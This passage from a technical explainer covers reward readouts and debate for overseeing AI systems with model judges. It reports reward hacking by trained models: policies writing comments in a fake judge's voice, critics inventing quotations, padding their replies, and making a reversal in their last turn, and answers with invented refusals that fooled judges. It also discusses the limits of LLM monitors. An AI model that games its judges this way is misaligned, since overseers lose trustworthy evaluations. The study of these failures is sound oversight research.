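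For probability readouts, the mean reward can replace the acceptance rate. The scores of a head trained on comparisons include an arbitrary constant, so the gap is meaningless for them, and developers should instead track AUROC among answers to the same prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds two measures that need no labels: the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A rise in either suggests saturation.

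Developers can also overestimate a policy's improvement if they measure accuracy on its sampled training answers. In Wang's runs with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on those answers rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. But when the policy took the most likely token at each step on new problems, it never improved on its initial accuracy. Training had mostly concentrated the policy's samples on answers it already favoured.

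Some developers use another language model to detect hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has judges rate suspicion from 0 to 10 and sets a separate threshold for each judge and task, because different judges use different parts of the scale. Such monitors can share the evaluator's blind spots, as Qwen3-14B did in Zhou's experiment. Simple statistics, such as answer length or the share of answers written as lists, would have exposed the changes Eisenstein and colleagues found. In Liu and colleagues' study, two strong judges gave high ratings to answers with invented refusals, and people discovered the refusals only by reading the answers.

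## Which readouts have debate experiments used, and did the choice matter?

A judge that reads a single answer has to find the errors without help. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second model, usually a copy of the first, argues against the answer. A judge that is weaker or less informed than the debaters reads the arguments and decides who is right, and its verdict determines the reward for both debaters. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that training a model to win would also train it to be honest.

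In some experiments, the developers assign each debater an answer to defend. In others, a proposer writes a solution and a critic attacks it. If the proposer answers 380 in the counting example, the critic could point out that four numbers in every block of ten qualify, those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9, so a hundred blocks contain 400. A judge can check this argument even if the judge would not have found it.

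Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF, where an evaluator hears from a single model that may be misleading it.

### Two rewards from one judgement

In a debate, the judge assigns probability p to debater A being right and 1 − p to debater B. The developer can use these probabilities directly as the debaters' rewards or transform them first, and the choice affects whether one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

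| Judge's p for A | Probabilities: A + B | Log-odds: A + B | Logarithms: A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1 | 1.39 − 1.39 = 0 | −0.22 − 1.61 = −1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 | 4.60 − 4.60 = 0 | −0.01 − 4.61 = −4.62 |

The two debaters' rewards always sum to 1 if they are probabilities and to 0 if they are log-odds, so the debaters cannot both gain. If the rewards are log-probabilities, their sum is highest when the judge is completely unsure. Each debater still prefers a judge who leans its way, but both can benefit from avoiding a decisive test.

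Suppose A can make a vague speech that leaves p at 0.40, or a specific claim that B may be able to refute. The specific claim is equally likely to move p to 0.80 or to 0.05. These are the expected rewards:

| Reward | A, vague | A, specific | B, vague | B, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | −0.78 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Logarithm | −0.92 | −1.61 | −0.51 | −0.83 |

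Under the probability reward, A makes the specific claim. Under the log-odds reward, A does better by being vague, but B does worse, so B has a reason to press A for specifics. Under the log-probability reward, both debaters do better if A stays vague, even though debate is meant to encourage specific claims.

The transform also changes how much more reward an honest debater gets than a dishonest one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures this difference by having a model argue once for the true answer and once for the false one. If the judge gives the honest model a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest one 0.6, the difference in log scores is 0.29. The experiments use a version based on the Brier score instead, because logarithms can be infinite. This version is twice the difference in probability, here 0.4. With GPT-4o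 mini judging 100 grade-school maths problems, it averaged between 1.37 and 1.42 for debate, but only 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. It was 1.24 when the judge heard no arguments, so consultancy gave less reason to be honest than the judge's unaided opinion did.

### Stated credences from human judges

The experiment by Michael and colleagues used people as judges, so stated confidence was the only readout available. The judges had to answer hard questions about short stories they had not read. Debaters had the full text and could quote short passages from it. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

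log₂(probability of the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

This is a strictly proper scoring rule. The interface showed judges what they would score under either outcome, and they learned the correct answer after every debate, so they had more help with calibration than most language-model judges get.

| Debaters | Format | Judge's accuracy | ECE of final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
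| People | Debate | 84% | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | 0.17 |

With human debaters, the same readout was better calibrated under debate than under consultancy, so the protocol can affect calibration as well as accuracy. Even in human debates, judges who stated at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 took the place of the humans, it argued too poorly for the format to make a clear difference.

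Michael and colleagues scored each debater by log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their side, so the two scores did not add up to a constant. If the judge gave each side 50%, both debaters scored −1, for a total of −2, while a 90% to 10% split gave them −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. The debaters were people competing for places on a leaderboard, and the study did not test whether another formula would have changed how they argued.

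### Choosing speeches without training

Two studies from 2024 used language models as debaters and judges without changing any weights. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, describes both studies' methods in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Khan and colleagues sampled several versions of a speech, using a placeholder for the opponent's turn, and kept the version that did best with the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* had a language model pick the most persuasive version directly.

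Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the speeches, so the choice of transform can't have affected which ones Khan and colleagues kept. If the judge chooses directly between speeches, no number is needed. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges with reading comprehension. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* found the same, but its results on other tasks were weaker.

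### A direct test of the reward

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared readouts most directly in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama-3-8B to debate the same kind of questions about short stories, in two rounds with simultaneous speeches. Anthropic (2023) had earlier trained Claude on single-round debates, but according to Arnesen and colleagues, that training did not make the judge more accurate.

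Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. When they asked it to state a probability, its answers were overconfident and badly calibrated. It also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They therefore finetuned it on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, labelled with human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. Some of those labels were credences that people had stated in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

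The finetuned judge wrote both a verdict and a confidence level, but neither became the reward. The best-calibrated readout was the probability the judge gave to each debater's name at the verdict. These probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 before finetuning and were more spread out afterwards. Cross-entropy training on verdicts from people who sometimes disagree may explain the change.

They then trained the debaters with a modified form of DPO. Whenever the debater in training had a turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and each continued to its own final judgement. A first-round speech therefore led to two complete debates, and its score C was the average of the judge's two final probabilities. Standard DPO would record only which speech scored higher. Their version gives the first speech a soft target:

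P(first speech preferred) = σ(γ · r₁ − γ · r₂)

Here r is the reward computed from C, and γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. They tried C, log C and logit C as the reward, as well as standard DPO, which always sets the target for the better speech to 1. In this worked example, γ is 7 when the reward is the probability C, as in their main debate runs. For log C and logit C, γ is set so that all three rewards give the same target for the first pair.

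| Scores of the two speeches | Probability | Logarithm | Log-odds | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1 |

The logarithm puts most weight on differences between losing speeches, and log-odds puts most weight on differences near either end of the scale. For a fair comparison, Arnesen and colleagues scaled the three rewards so that the preferred speeches got the same total weight over the whole training set. These are the win rates of the resulting debaters:

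| Debater | Against the starting model | Against standard DPO | Against the probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on logarithm | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Trained on log-odds | 76% | 71% | 42% |

The probability reward also clearly beat standard DPO, so keeping the strength of the judge's preference mattered more than the choice of transform. *Constitutional AI* similarly found, informally, that soft labels work better than hard ones.

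The narrow lead of the plain probability is weaker evidence. Each reward had only one round of training, and the same judge decided who won, so the win rates measure how well a debater persuades that judge. There are no figures for the judge's accuracy with each transform. The close result also fits the judge's calibration. Near the middle of the scale, log-odds is almost linear in the probability, so the two give nearly the same relative rewards. They would differ more with an overconfident judge whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

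The experiment is also weak evidence about whether a logarithmic reward encourages debaters to be vague, because Arnesen and colleagues averaged the two outcomes of a first-round speech before taking the logarithm. This penalised risky claims less than in the earlier example. They did not train a debater on the judge's stated confidence or on repeated votes. Their calibration results favour the token probability over stated confidence, but don't show that it trains better debaters.

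### The same readout under debate and consultancy

Their main experiment kept the probability reward and changed the protocol. Training made debaters much more persuasive, and the final model beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between better-trained copies, even though the reward never used the correct answers. Training consultants also made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

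Fully trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as the starting model, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves. Debaters' win rates under the judge they trained against and under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The lower correlation suggests that consultants had learned to exploit weaknesses of the judge they trained against.

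Two further tests used the consultants' speeches in other ways. These are the judge's accuracies averaged over all the stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, separately, with the probabilities averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The step from 68% to 72% comes from combining the judge's probabilities differently. Suppose a gullible judge gives 0.8 to answer A after hearing a consultant for A, and 0.7 to answer B after hearing a consultant for B. The second judgement leaves 0.3 for A, so the average for A is 0.55. Averaging removes the judge's general tendency to agree with whichever consultant it hears. The rest of the gain came from letting the judge compare arguments directly, and from debate training. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judgements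 were just as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

### Single-token probabilities in best-of-N selection

Arcadia Alignment studied debates in which the proposer writes its own solution. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A Qwen3.6 judge with 35 billion parameters then answered "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution was right, and the score was the normalised probability of "yes". To imitate training, the researchers selected solutions that scored high and critiques that lowered the score. They then measured how often the selected solutions were right.

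They chose single-token probabilities because best-of-N selection needs scores without ties. If they had instead counted five votes per solution, and all 50 solutions had a 90% chance of a favourable vote, about 30 would win all five, and the program would have to choose among those at random. The drawback of single-token probabilities is that the judge can't reason before it answers, which makes the setup less like real training.

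On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their scores but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study, found no benefit from rebuttals on code, logic and maths problems, where its judge gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect.

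Using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to accuracy. A follow-up posted with the study may explain why. Averaging the judge's scores over all the extra critiques had a large effect, while searching them for the most damaging one had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. Part of debate's apparent benefit may therefore come from a less noisy score. A developer could get some of that benefit by sampling several critiques of each solution and averaging the judge's probabilities.

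Arcadia Alignment also changed the readout in one test on the programming problems. The judge reasoned in writing, and the score was the share of favourable verdicts in eight samples. The conclusions about critics and rebuttals stayed the same, but solutions selected without a critic became more accurate. The written reasoning is the more likely cause, because eight votes are a coarser measure than a token probability, but the test changed the reasoning and the readout together. Ties matter less when there are critiques, because eight votes on each of 50 critiques add up to 400 votes on one solution.

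### Eight votes in a full training run

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google DeepMind policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition-style maths problems. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge reasoned and voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

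Vote shares are easy to use with this constant-sum reward, but not with a logarithmic or log-odds reward, which has no finite value for the critic when all eight votes go to the proposer. That happens 43% of the time if the judge votes for the proposer with probability 0.9.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

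Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Without a critic, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every answer included them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The judge voted eight times in both settings, so the number of votes can't explain the difference. But for debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. Both changes slow the proposer's learning, which could delay hacking but doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. The statistics treat several answers to the same question as independent, so the 2-point difference is less certain than it appears.

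A weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to reply in under 50 words, benefited more from debate than the ordinary judge did. It stayed accurate longest when the proposer could answer the critic, and it was easiest to hack when there was no critic. The proposer's reply did not help the ordinary judge.

One side experiment did compare different kinds of reward. The judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked this reward faster than it hacked the average of seven votes on single solutions. That could count against coarse 1/0 rewards, but the judge was also asked a different question for each reward. Kenton and colleagues think the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, which more votes would not fix.

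### Critics that hack the judge

Debate adds a second model that can mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a summary of the paper that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but risked leaving too little room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, critics used bold type and capital letters, and those facing the weaker judge invented quotations. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward of 1 − r rose when the score fell, and training overrode the prompt.

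Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept some dishonesty from it. Developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's behaviour matters only through its effect on that answer.

In another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, the proposer improved even while the critic misled the judge. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated competition maths problems, and the judge gave a three-way verdict. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then called the solution wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still rose, and its final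 accuracy fell between those from training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. These results come from one random seed.

A likely explanation is that the algorithm subtracted the average reward of each group. If harsh language lowers the scores of all solutions, right ones can still score above wrong ones. How much of that difference survives depends on the readout. Suppose the critic's tone lowers the log-odds of all four solutions in the counting example by the same amount:

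| Solution | Original probability | Log-odds lowered by 3 | Log-odds lowered by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.032 |
| B (right) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.011 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| D (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

In the last column, the judge rejects all four solutions but still ranks them in the same order. With eight votes per solution, all four would get zero favourable votes about 71% of the time, and in those cases the proposer would learn nothing from the group. Token probabilities would still separate the right solutions from the wrong ones, but the differences would be tiny. Log-odds rewards would differ by as much as before, because the shift cancels. This assumes that the token probabilities are accurate at such low values and that the critic's tone affects all solutions equally, whereas a real critic adapts its attack to each solution.

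None of the 2026 training runs changed only the readout, so this remains a prediction. A developer could test part of it with little extra compute by saving transcripts from a debate run and rescoring them with votes, token probabilities and stated confidence.

Log-odds also has a drawback in debate, because it rewards the critic for pushing a very low score even lower. When the judge's probability for the proposer falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the critic gains 0.009 under the probability reward but 2.3 under log-odds. A developer could give the proposer a reward of log p, which preserves differences between low scores, and the critic a reward of 1 − p, which gives it almost nothing for lowering the score further. But the rewards would no longer have a constant sum, and the proposer would again have some reason to avoid risky claims.
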